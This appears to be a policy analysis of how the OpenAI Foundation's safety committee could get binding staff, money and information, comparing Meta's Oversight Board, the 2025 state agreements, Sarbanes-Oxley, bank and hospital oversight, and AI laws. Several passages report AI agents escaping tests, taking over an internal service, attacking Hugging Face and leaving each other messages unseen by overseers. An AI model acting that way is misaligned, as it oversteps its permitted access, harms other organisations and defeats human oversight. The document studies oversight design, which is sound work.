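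California went further in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. The money went to new charities, such as the California Endowment, whose boards were separate from the companies. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that OpenAI's restructuring had abandoned this model. But those charities received money to spend on public causes and did not have to supervise the insurers. OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have moved its nonprofit closer to that role, and campaigners fought the plan because the nonprofit would have given up control. For a charity whose purpose concerns how AI is developed, control matters more than having an endowment independent of the company.

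The Novo Nordisk Foundation also gets its money from the company it controls, and the foundation and the drugmaker began sharing a chair in 2025. They are therefore less separate than critics of OpenAI suggested when they told The Chronicle that the foundation differs because it has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants.

A smaller step would be to put money for oversight in a separate fund. At a spending rate of 4 percent, a fund of $525 million would provide $21 million a year indefinitely. Creating it would take about 0.3 percent of the Foundation's wealth at the end of 2025. The fund would have to hold investments unrelated to OpenAI. Its trustees would release money to the SSC, or to the SSC members who serve only the Foundation, without asking the full board. That way, the investigators' pay wouldn't depend on OpenAI's share price or the goodwill of its directors.

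The fund would leave half a billion dollars less for grants, and an office with a guaranteed income might become wasteful or look for work to justify itself. Published accounts and an outside review every few years would limit that risk. The fund would not change the incentives of the directors who receive the investigators' reports, because they would still be responsible for the rest of the endowment.

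Alternatively, OpenAI Group could pay the SSC a fixed percentage of its revenue. With annual revenue of about $50 billion, 0.05 percent would raise $25 million, and the Foundation would not have to sell anything. However, this would give the overseers a small financial interest in the company's growth. A flat sum that rises with inflation would avoid this but could become too small as the company takes on riskier work.

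A fee also has to be safe from renegotiation, because it is harder to criticize a company that will later decide whether to renew your funding. People can still criticize an organization that has already paid them. For example, PICO California, a network of religious and community groups, accepted a $450,000 grant from the OpenAI Foundation and planned to stay in the coalition pressing it to change.

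### Meta's Oversight Board

In 2019 Facebook, now called Meta, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for its Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews the company's hardest decisions about which posts to remove. The trust was an attempt to protect the board's funding from the company's later decisions, since Facebook could not take the money back if it disliked a ruling. The board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its policy recommendations do not.

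The trust had ample money when the board first had serious trouble getting information. Facebook ran a program called cross-check, which gave posts by politicians, celebrities and other prominent users extra review before moderators could remove them. When the company asked the board in early 2021 to review its suspension of Donald Trump, it did not mention the program. The board asked whether Trump's account had gone through the ordinary process, and Facebook then mentioned cross-check but said it affected only a small number of decisions. That September The Wall Street Journal reported that cross-check covered millions of users.

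The board responded in an October 2021 transparency report that Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming" about cross-check, sometimes failing to provide relevant information and at other times giving incomplete answers. Facebook admitted that it should not have called the number of decisions small. The board had money, staff and a direct question to ask, but it learned the scale of the program from a newspaper's reporting on leaked documents.

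Because its funding was protected, the Oversight Board could rebuke Meta, the company that had created it, without putting that year's salaries at risk. In December 2022 it published a long opinion that criticized Meta's cross-check program for serving the company's business interests.

The trust soon needed more money, and Meta promised another $150 million in 2022. In spring 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026), and the trust warned employees of job cuts. By April 2026 Meta had cut the board's funding significantly and signaled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, sources told Platformer (*Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*). Staff expected another round of layoffs. The sources also said that Meta might stop funding the board after 2028, and that the trust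 might set up a new body to do similar work for other platforms.

In May the board's co-chair, Carozza, announced a "top-up" that would keep the board running through 2028 (*Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). The board did not disclose the amount, but MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* puts it at $13 million. If that is right, the new money is less than half of what Meta had promised for a single year in 2024. The board may have other money left in the trust, so the top-up may not be its full budget.

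Meta could regain influence over the board because the trust was too small to last. Facebook first put in $130 million, which would last a little over four years at $30 million a year. To spend $30 million a year indefinitely, using 4 percent of its assets annually, the trust would have needed $750 million, nearly six times as much. The company could not take back what it had given, but it could decide whether to give more, so every few years the board had to negotiate with the company it was judging.

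It is harder to say how much the board achieved with the money. It made more than 300 policy recommendations between 2020 and 2025, and Meta carried out about 75 percent of them, according to MediaPost. That is a respectable record for advice the company was free to ignore, but the percentage counts a clearer notice to users the same as a major change of policy. The board also did not stop Meta from changing direction. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) describes a year in which the company dismantled much of its system for moderating content and handed more of the work to AI and users. The board criticized parts of this and still received its top-up.

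The OpenAI Foundation is in a stronger position than Meta's board. It owns shares that could pay for a permanent fund, so it would not have to ask OpenAI Group for more money, and the SSC can halt a release while it waits for an answer. However, a fund alone would not have made the committee aware in May 2026 that agents were leaving each other messages. The money would pay for people to investigate, but they would still need a right to see the company's records and interview its staff.

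## The conditions California and Delaware set for OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation's clearest legal claim to information and staff comes from the restructuring agreements of October 2025. California and Delaware could have gone to court to stop the restructuring, but agreed not to object in return for a list of promises from OpenAI. These promises are the leading attempt so far to give a nonprofit board at an AI company a binding claim to resources. They define the board's powers in some detail but are much vaguer about its resources.

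### How the agreements bind OpenAI

Both states investigated for more than a year before agreeing to terms. The Delaware Department of Justice hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyze the plan. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta described "extensive negotiations" that had won concessions on safety, the use of charitable assets and keeping OpenAI in the state.

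The memorandum between the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI has 28 clauses and no end date, and neither side can cancel it alone. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fine for a broken promise, so the attorney general's main remedy would be to ask the court to enforce it.

California's agreement not to object also depended on OpenAI having supplied accurate and complete information. If OpenAI held back something important, the state could argue that it was free to challenge the restructuring. A court would probably hesitate to undo it, because investors have since put a great deal of money into the new company, including $122 billion in March 2026, according to Not For Private Gain.

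The attorney general and the nonprofit are the only parties to the memorandum. OpenAI Group, which has the engineers, the models and most of the information, is not a party, so California depends on the nonprofit to hold the company to the terms. The memorandum protects the nonprofit's control over the business, but the person who signed it for the nonprofit was a deputy general counsel at OpenAI OpCo, LLC, one of the group's for-profit companies.

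Delaware's Statement of No Objection covers nearly the same commitments. Not For Private Gain assessed twenty and matched all to a paragraph of the Delaware statement except the two about keeping OpenAI's headquarters and charitable assets in California. Delaware's public summary describes the nonprofit's access to the company's staff and research but doesn't mention who settles disagreements about that access. The summary is a short press release, though, and may leave out details that are in the full statement.

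### The clauses that affect oversight capacity

Ten of California's clauses affect what the Foundation's directors can learn, whom they can call on and how independent they are.

| Clause | What OpenAI promised | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Approval right | A contract gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions | OpenAI has not published the contract |
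| 10. Chair's access | The SSC's chair attends the company's board meetings and receives its papers | Other SSC members have no such right |
| 11. Power to halt | The SSC can require precautions or halt a release | No mention of internal tests |
| 13. Staff and resources | The company provides what the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge | No headcount, budget or deadline |
| 14. Second director | One director besides the SSC's chair serves only the nonprofit | No right to the company's information |
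| 15. Independence | Most of the company's directors are independent | The company's board decides who qualifies |
| 17. Public reports | The company reports at least once a year on progress toward its mission | No mention of oversight or its resources |
| 18. Meetings | Company executives and nonprofit directors meet the attorney general regularly | No role for the SSC |
| 20. Experts | The nonprofit pays for experts whom the attorney general hires | Only for a few major transactions |
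| 21. Training | Directors on both boards study their two sets of duties every year | The company's compliance chief helps to teach them |

The SSC's approval right may cover more than its power to halt a release. It applies to safety and security practices in "model development and deployment", and testing an unreleased model is part of development. The SSC could therefore argue that it may stop a dangerous test. The company could reply that the memorandum preserves only the "current practice" from before the restructuring. Outsiders do not know whether the committee approved internal tests then.

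Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has never publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security matter. For instance, Not For Private Gain has asked whether the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the contract.

California should already have the contract, because OpenAI must promptly give the attorney general a copy and any important amendment. OpenAI must also give advance notice of important changes to the SSC's authority. The memorandum sets no similar requirements for the Support and Services Agreement, under which the company provides staff and resources. The attorney general can request or subpoena that agreement, but would not automatically find out if the Foundation agreed to accept less help.

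### The promise of staff and resources

Clause 13 requires the Support and Services Agreement to give the nonprofit access to the company's employees, research, intellectual property, AI models and technical tools, as well as help with operations and programs. The nonprofit can also ask for anything else it reasonably needs for its mission, which includes overseeing the company as well as giving grants. The company cannot end the agreement without the nonprofit's written consent.

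The best feature of clause 13 is that if the Foundation's board and the company cannot agree, the board's decision about what it reasonably requires "shall control". Normally, a company that lends staff to its overseer would decide how many it could spare. Under this clause, if the board asked for twenty engineers for three months and the company offered five, the board could insist on twenty. The company could still argue that twenty was unreasonable, but the contract leaves that decision to the board.

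The weakness of Clause 13 is that it requires nothing specific from the company until the Foundation asks. It sets no minimum number of staff, no budget and no deadline for meeting a request. If the Foundation never asked for staff, OpenAI could comply fully while the Foundation had nobody overseeing the company.

A breach would therefore be hard to prove. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the clause because it saw no dedicated oversight staff and no chief executive at the nonprofit. But the company would have breached the clause only if it had refused or stalled a reasonable request, and no such refusal is publicly known. If the Foundation never made a request, the complaint should be about its directors' duty of care rather than the company's conduct.

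Clause 13 of the memorandum requires the company to provide resources to the nonprofit as a whole and does not mention the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The *OpenAI Report Card* overstates the clause by claiming that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource that committee properly, which no clause does.

Because of that omission, if the company refused the SSC's request for engineers, the committee would need the full board to overrule the refusal. If all eleven directors took part, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano would need four more votes, all from directors who also help to run the business that would lose the engineers. If those directors voted no, the nonprofit would have no remedy under the memorandum, because the board would have determined that it did not need the engineers.

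The lack of a deadline matters most after an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after it discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. If the SSC asked the company for engineers and then took the request to the full board, the process could easily take more than two days.

The Foundation also probably could not use the clause to get cash. "Resources" might include money, but all the examples are services or access, so the Foundation may have to pay outside investigators itself. The arrangements must also preserve the value of the company's intellectual property, and managers could cite that requirement to argue for delay.

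The advantage of clause 13's vague wording is that the board can ask for more staff as its needs grow, whereas a fixed headcount of five might have become a ceiling. In October 2025, few people would have guessed how many investigators the SSC might want after hundreds of AI agents attacked another company. But OpenAI could have promised a minimum and still let the board ask for more.

### The second director and the independent majority

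California's clause on the second director calls for "at least one current NFP director", NFP meaning the nonprofit. On a strict reading, this director must have already been on the Foundation's board in October 2025 and must give up a seat on the company's board, which would exclude Christiano, who joined in September 2026. On a looser reading, the director only has to be in office when the year runs out. Delaware instead requires at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who do not serve on the company's board. Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies that requirement.

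OpenAI and its critics have both taken the looser view. The OpenAI Foundation presented the appointment as building on the commitments it made during the reviews by the two attorneys general. The campaigners' report card counts the requirement as met, though "just barely". Not For Private Gain's paraphrase of the clause omits the word "current".

The strict reading would have reduced the overlap between the boards only slightly more than the looser one did. Before Christiano's appointment, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also served on the company's board. Moving one of them off the company's board would have left eight of ten (80 percent) with both roles, while adding Christiano left nine of eleven (82 percent). His appointment also brought in a specialist in AI alignment, which reshuffling existing directors would not have done.

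OpenAI can satisfy the independence clause even more easily, because OpenAI Group's board decides whether its own members are independent. Not For Private Gain rated this commitment "potentially noncompliant" too, citing the directors' business ties to OpenAI. It acknowledged that Sam Altman is the only director who belongs to management, so OpenAI complies if independence is defined narrowly as not being part of management. The directors would openly break the promise only if they declared that most of them were not independent. An attorney general could argue that they had judged in bad faith, but that is much harder to show than a breach of a fixed limit on business dealings.

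The memorandum also requires the company's board to have committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance, each made up entirely of independent directors. These committees would naturally examine a contract with a supplier in which a director owns shares. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public confirmation that the committees existed, and OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its conflict of interest policy.

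### What the attorney general can find out

California's memorandum requires senior people from OpenAI to be available to the attorney general every quarter, and more often if necessary. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also help set the agenda and supply timely information about its operations and its progress toward the mission.

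The attorney general is therefore due to meet with the company twice as often as with the charity that controls it. The memorandum does not require anyone from the SSC to attend, although that committee should know the most about safety and its chair, Kolter, does not serve on the company's board. Some SSC members may attend because they also sit on the Mission & Strategy Committee, and Bonta's office can ask for Kolter. If it doesn't, it may hear about safety mainly from the managers responsible for it.

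Not For Private Gain found no public information about how often these meetings take place or what the participants discuss. Privacy may let executives speak more frankly, but it also means that only the participants can tell whether the meetings are useful.

The attorney general can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. Suppose the company, before a stock market listing, asked the Foundation to give up its sole right to appoint directors. The Foundation would have to give California 21 days' notice that includes all the important facts. California could hire lawyers and bankers to study the request, and the Foundation would have to pay their reasonable costs. If the notice left out required information, it would not count as filed, and the 21 days would not begin.

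These terms are good for an overseer because the state picks the experts and does not have to pay them, and OpenAI only delays its own plans by withholding information. But the terms apply to only four kinds of decision: a change of control, a change of mission, a reduction in the Foundation's special rights, and a move of either headquarters out of California. For other events, such as a model escaping from a test or a safety team losing its leader, the state must pay for its own experts.

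The experts also work for the attorney general rather than the Foundation's board. The SSC reviews models all year but has no comparable right to choose outside experts at the company's expense.

### Compliance after one year

In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant with five of the twenty commitments and "presumed compliant" with eight. It rated three potentially noncompliant, one partially compliant and one uncertain, and found it too early to judge the other two. The table gives its ratings for the commitments that affect oversight capacity. The review did not rate the clause on experts.

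| Commitment | Rating in September 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SSC's approval right | Presumed compliant | Contract unpublished |
| Chair's access | Presumed compliant | No sign of a change |
| Power to halt releases | Compliant | Kolter's testimony about delayed models is still the main evidence |
| Staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | No public sign of staff dedicated to oversight |
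| Second director | To be determined | Christiano fills the role |
| Independent majority | Potentially noncompliant | OpenAI has not explained which directors it counts as independent, or why |
| Public reports | To be determined | No report has come to light |
| Meetings with the attorney general | Presumed compliant | No public record |
| Directors' training | Presumed compliant | No public record |

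"Presumed compliant" mostly means that Not For Private Gain found no sign of a breach. The public would not expect proof that directors had attended a training course, but outsiders also have to presume that OpenAI is honoring the approval right, which is the charity's main way of controlling safety.

The annual report should have made this easier to check. Not For Private Gain expected the first one around late October 2026, the anniversary of the restructuring, but none had come to light by early December. OpenAI may have published one without attracting attention. The memorandum also sets no exact date, so OpenAI could argue that a report by the end of the calendar year would be on time.

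Even a report delivered on time might not mention the SSC's resources. It has to cover progress toward the mission, so OpenAI, which writes it, could fill it with medical discoveries, grants and safety research. The memorandum does not require the Foundation to add its own account of how well it can supervise the company.

Besides figures on support for the SSC, Not For Private Gain called for the report to explain how OpenAI would carry out a promise in its Charter, the statement of principles that the memorandum requires the company to publish. The promise is to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Foundation's directors would need reliable information about rival developers as well as their own company to know when the promise applied.

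OpenAI's public account deals with structure more than resources. Neither OpenAI's page about its structure nor the Foundation's announcement of Christiano's appointment gives a headcount or budget for oversight staff.

OpenAI had also not updated one of its main safety documents to match the agreements. The Preparedness Framework sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe to release. According to Not For Private Gain, it was last updated in April 2025, so it did not reflect that the SSC belongs to the nonprofit or that the committee can stop a release. Employees who relied on it would not have learned the extent of the committee's authority. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

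The campaigners conclude in their report card that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". That is a reasonable verdict on the Foundation's board but less fair on OpenAI's mission, where they criticize the company for dropping references to safety. The memorandum ties OpenAI to the mission stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain knew of no public change to the mission since the restructuring.

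### The rule that directors consider only the mission

Not For Private Gain's third "potentially noncompliant" rating concerns the rule that decisions about safety and security must consider only the mission. The campaigners argue that the attack on Hugging Face casts doubt on whether OpenAI puts safety first in practice. That doubt is reasonable, but the attack does not show that anyone broke the rule.

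The rule in the company's certificate applies to its board and to the members of the SSC. Staff, not directors, advised against stopping the hacking test on 27 June 2026, and there is no public evidence that any director took part in restarting the tests in July. If nobody told the directors about the problem, they made no decision in which they could have weighed profit against safety. The published terms don't require the company to report such events to the people who owe the strictest duty in the agreements, so that duty may have had no effect on the year's most serious safety failure.

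### The investigations and California's lawsuit

Bonta's office announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on 30 September. According to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*, it was part of a broader inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of the company's models. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported in early November that Delaware had also served an investigative subpoena.

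Delaware's investigation could be especially relevant to the Foundation's board because Kathy Jennings, who represents the charity's beneficiaries, could ask what the directors knew about the company's tests, when they knew it and what help they had requested.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without enough safeguards and misled the public about how it tested them. He also accuses the company of missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped, breaking its internal policies and putting growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these allegations.

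Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. No public evidence shows how many the SSC knew about. If the company had not told the committee about all of them, the state learned in a few weeks of investigation about incidents that the Foundation had not learned about in a year of formal control.

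Bonta and OpenAI disagree about how much the company has cooperated. Bonta accuses OpenAI of thwarting his investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office and would continue to (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

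The lawsuit came less than seven weeks after the subpoena of 30 September, and companies often negotiate for longer than that about what they must hand over. But OpenAI had also promised California timely information about its operations. If Bonta's account is accurate, his office did not get the information it wanted about the company's most serious safety problem, despite the promise of regular meetings.

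Pusateri also said that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that act against instructions. The comparison with other labs has some merit. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organizations' systems during testing, although it considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious.

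### Why California relied on other laws

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither law concerns charities. The complaint's introduction does not mention the restructuring agreements, and neither Xinhua nor Boone reports any claim based on them. On this evidence, California is treating the matter as a danger to the public and a deception of consumers, not as a failure of charitable oversight.

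Consumer law lets California compare OpenAI's public statements about safety with what its staff did, without having to show what any director was thinking. The Unfair Competition Law, unlike the memorandum, also provides for fines. The memorandum does not affect either side's rights in other litigation, so the state can sue under consumer law now and still enforce the memorandum later.

California might also have struggled to find a clause that OpenAI had broken. The memorandum does not require the company to monitor its tests, to notify the SSC when agents escape or to provide the committee with investigators. OpenAI could have kept all its promises about oversight capacity even if every factual allegation in the complaint's introduction is true.

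California is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted 80 incidents once for each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

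The court order Bonta is seeking could matter more than the money. It would require OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It could also bring closer monitoring of the company's tests, but it would not necessarily give the Foundation's board more information or staff.

The lawsuit also gives the Foundation conflicting interests. As a defendant, it has reason to side with the company against the state. But its best defense might be that managers did not tell the SSC about the escapes, and that argument would hurt the company. Lawyers representing both defendants could not easily make that argument, and the Foundation's directors would need separate advice even to decide whether to make it.

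If the case goes ahead, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. California could then ask for the SSC's minutes, its requests for staff and the company's replies.

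## Ways to make the resources a legal requirement

OpenAI Group must give the Foundation whatever help it reasonably needs, but no published term sets a minimum, and the Foundation's directors don't have to ask for any help. The two organizations could turn this open-ended obligation into a fixed amount of staff, money and information, or an investor, a regulator, a court or a legislature could require them to.

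### Who can impose a requirement, and who can drop it

| Instrument | Who can impose it | Who can enforce it | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bylaw or resolution of the nonprofit | The nonprofit's directors | The directors, or an attorney general if ignoring it breaches their duties | The directors vote again |
| Company charter | The company's directors and stockholders | Stockholders, including the nonprofit | Another vote, unless the charter also requires the nonprofit's consent |
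| Contract between nonprofit and company | Both organizations | Either of them, and anyone else to whom the contract gives that right | Both agree to change it |
| Investor or lender terms | Whoever supplies the money | The same investor or lender | The investor waives the terms or sells, or the company repays the loan |
| Condition of regulatory approval | A regulator whose consent the company needs | The regulator, usually in court | The regulator agrees to a change or stops enforcing it |
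| Court-supervised settlement | The two sides in a lawsuit, with a judge's approval | Either side, and the judge can punish disobedience | The judge approves a change, or the term runs out |
| Statute | A legislature | An agency or attorney general, sometimes private parties | A new law, or weaker rules from the agency |

The Foundation's directors could give the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) ten staff by resolution and reverse the decision a week later. Changing a contract with OpenAI Group would require both sides to agree, but nine people sit on both boards, so largely the same people would decide for each side. Either the resolution or the contract would be much harder to change if changes also required the consent of someone outside both boards.

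An investor can insist on better oversight as a condition of investing, much as Blue Bell's rescuer insisted on a say in its board. Investors in an AI company have reason to fear accidents, but few would want to pay for an office that may delay profitable releases. Their special rights also tend to end when the company goes public.

A regulator has the most leverage before it approves a restructuring, and California and Delaware have already approved OpenAI's. According to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, the states' attorneys general can now oversee the Foundation's remaining control functions and the promises OpenAI made. Their oversight was broader before the restructuring because the nonprofit managed the business.

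California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident may give the state a second chance to require oversight resources. A settlement could bind both defendants, the Foundation and OpenAI Group, and a judge could hold either in contempt for breaking it. But the state would have to ask for the resources, and OpenAI might win the case or settle for money alone.

Only a statute can require a developer that needs no approval and faces no lawsuit to provide these resources. Legislatures have required resources for overseers in other industries, with mixed results.

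### Audit committees under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. At many companies, managers had in practice chosen the accountants who checked their figures. Section 301 gave that choice to the audit committee, whose members may not accept consulting or advisory fees from the company. The SEC, which enforces US securities law, lists five requirements for these committees: independent members, control over the outside accountant, a procedure for complaints, authority to hire advisers, and funding.

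The funding rule is the most useful model for an AI safety committee. Under the U.S. Code, a company must provide "appropriate funding, as determined by the audit committee" to pay the accountants and any advisers the committee hires. A committee that suspects managers of inflating sales can therefore hire a law firm at the company's expense, and the chief executive has no say in the choice of firm or the fee. Employees must also have a confidential, anonymous way to report doubts about the accounts.

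Stock exchanges give companies that break these rules a chance to comply, and delist those that don't. Delisting hurts the shareholders whom the rules protect, so threatening it works better than doing it.

*The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on the Supply and Demand for Directors* (Linck, Netter and Yang, 2009) found that audit committees met more than twice as often after the Act as before it, and that the cost of insuring directors also more than doubled. Auditors interviewed for *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright, 2010) said audit committees had become far more active and powerful. But they also said management was still a driving force in hiring and dismissing auditors, although the law gives that decision to the committee.

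*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 papers, concluded that the quality of financial reporting appeared to have improved, but that the evidence that the Act caused the improvement was weak. Companies also made many other changes after Enron, and the Act's many provisions took effect close together, so researchers would struggle to isolate the effect of the funding rule.

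If OpenAI Group lists its shares, its audit committee will gain all these rights, including a statutory right to hire lawyers to look into a doubtful sales figure. The SSC will not gain them, because it belongs to the Foundation and does not oversee accounting. If agents escaped from a test, the SSC would have to rely on an unpublished contract instead.

### Risk officers and auditors in banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, went beyond a right to hire advisers. After the 2008 financial crisis, it began to demand stronger risk management from large banks. According to the OCC's *Bulletin 2025-51* (2025), the agency turned these demands into formal guidelines in 2014, with minimum standards for a bank's risk management and for its board.

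Under the guidelines, a covered bank must have risk management and internal audit units that are independent of the staff who make loans and trades. The heads of both units have unrestricted access to the board's committees, and directors approve their appointment, removal and pay. If a bank doesn't meet the guidelines, the OCC can demand a plan to comply and then issue a binding order.

In December 2025 the agency proposed raising the asset threshold for these standards from $50 billion to $700 billion, which would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to eight, according to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026). The OCC could still include a smaller bank with unusually complex or risky operations. It also asked whether to exempt banks that are well capitalized and well managed (Mayer Brown, 2026). There was no sign of a final rule by early December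 2026, so the 2014 standards appear to remain in force. But the proposal shows that an agency can release most of the covered banks from such a requirement without a vote in Congress.

Most of the evidence that the structure works comes from before it was compulsory. The banks that did well in Ellul and Yerramilli's study had chosen to give their risk officers power. A bank that does so only because a regulator requires it may benefit less.

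Wells Fargo is a discouraging example. The 2014 standards covered the bank while its employees, trying to meet sales targets, were opening accounts that customers had not asked for. Investigators working for the independent directors reported in 2017 that management had told the board in 2015 of about 230 dismissals over these practices. Directors learned from the bank's settlements with the authorities in September 2016 that the number was about 5,300. For years, risk staff in the retail bank had reported to the head of that business. A chief risk officer with direct access to the board is of limited use if the people who see the problem don't report to that officer.

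### Monitors after hospital sales

When a for-profit company takes over an American nonprofit hospital, state law often requires the attorney general to review the sale. The state can block the sale or set conditions, such as keeping an emergency room open, and can require someone to check that the buyer complies. These reviews are the closest precedent for the restructuring agreements, because in both cases a business has to keep serving a charity's purpose.

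Jill Horwitz's *Making Profits and Providing Care* (2005) found that for-profit hospitals were the most likely to offer profitable services and government hospitals the most likely to offer unprofitable ones, with nonprofits often in between. Discussing OpenAI, Horwitz told Axios that nonprofits and for-profits acting together need oversight, which "should be funded by the entity, because the entity has all the money". She drew this argument from mergers between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals.

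Some conversion laws already shift review costs to the parties to a deal. Rhode Island's hospital conversion law makes them pay for experts who help the state review it. The law applies again if the hospital later changes hands, and in 2024 the Rhode Island Attorney General used it to set conditions on the transfer of two hospitals from Prospect Medical Holdings to the Centurion Foundation. California and Delaware have no comparable statute for AI companies and had to negotiate their terms with OpenAI.

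In Washington, D.C., a for-profit company needs the attorney general's approval to take control of a nonprofit health care provider. The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Announces Agreement* describes a court-filed deal in which the hospital company UHS agreed to pay $610,000 for delaying such a review. UHS, George Washington University and the medical group involved also agreed to keep supplying documents. OpenAI's memorandum with California sets no fine for withholding information.

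A monitor can check only what the parties promised. In 2019, the for-profit hospital chain HCA bought the nonprofit Mission Hospital in North Carolina for $1.5 billion. Mountain Xpress reports that the sale came with an independent monitor, whose reviews generally found HCA in compliance. Yet in December 2023 the state's attorney general sued HCA, alleging that it had broken promises about emergency and cancer care. Two months later, federal officials found that conditions at the hospital had put patients in immediate jeopardy. HCA argued that the purchase agreement did not cover the quality of care. A monitor would also have little to check under a promise as vague as OpenAI's.

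### What AI rules say about resources for overseers

The European Union has the most direct rule. Developers can follow its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI has signed the code. The safety and security chapter covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. It requires a developer to assign responsibility for overseeing these risks, managing them and checking that the safeguards work. Measure 8.2 requires the developer's management body to make sure that the people responsible have suitable staff, money, information and computing power.

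The measure could help the SSC because the code allows a developer to assign oversight to its board or to another suitable independent body. If the SSC were named as that body, OpenAI would have to give it appropriate resources or risk falling short of the code. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. But the code gives no figures for the resources, and the SSC would have no right to enforce it.

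California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. A large developer must write, follow and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025). The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices", but the law doesn't specify what these must include. JD Supra's *California SB 53* sensibly advises companies to make sure the board or senior leaders know about the framework, though this isn't a legal requirement.

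SB 53 does reach directors through its whistleblower rules. A large developer must let employees who work on catastrophic risks report dangers anonymously, and it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. At OpenAI, these would be the directors of OpenAI Group. The SSC's chair should also see the reports, because he receives what the company regularly shares with its board about safety. But a quarterly summary would have come too late to stop the hacking tests in July.

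Incident reports under SB 53 go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law counts a loss of control over a model as an incident only if it causes death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face may not have qualified on that ground. The July 2026 version of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would have counted any loss of control over a frontier model, and its reports would also have gone to the government.

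*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that were under discussion in early December 2026, none of which is law.

| Rule or proposal | Who checks the developer | Does it reach the board? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer's own overseers and outside evaluators, with the European Commission above them | Yes, through the duty to provide resources |
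| SB 53 | California receives reports and can sue | Partly, through quarterly whistleblower reports |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department | Verifiers would assess governance but report to the government |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers, with government approval before a release | No role for boards in published descriptions |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | No role for boards in published descriptions |

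The oversight proposed in the FRONTIER Act comes closest to the work of a board. The bill's July version would have required developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain a licensed verifier. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the verifier would have had access to unredacted records "at any time" and 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. A developer that broke these rules could have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

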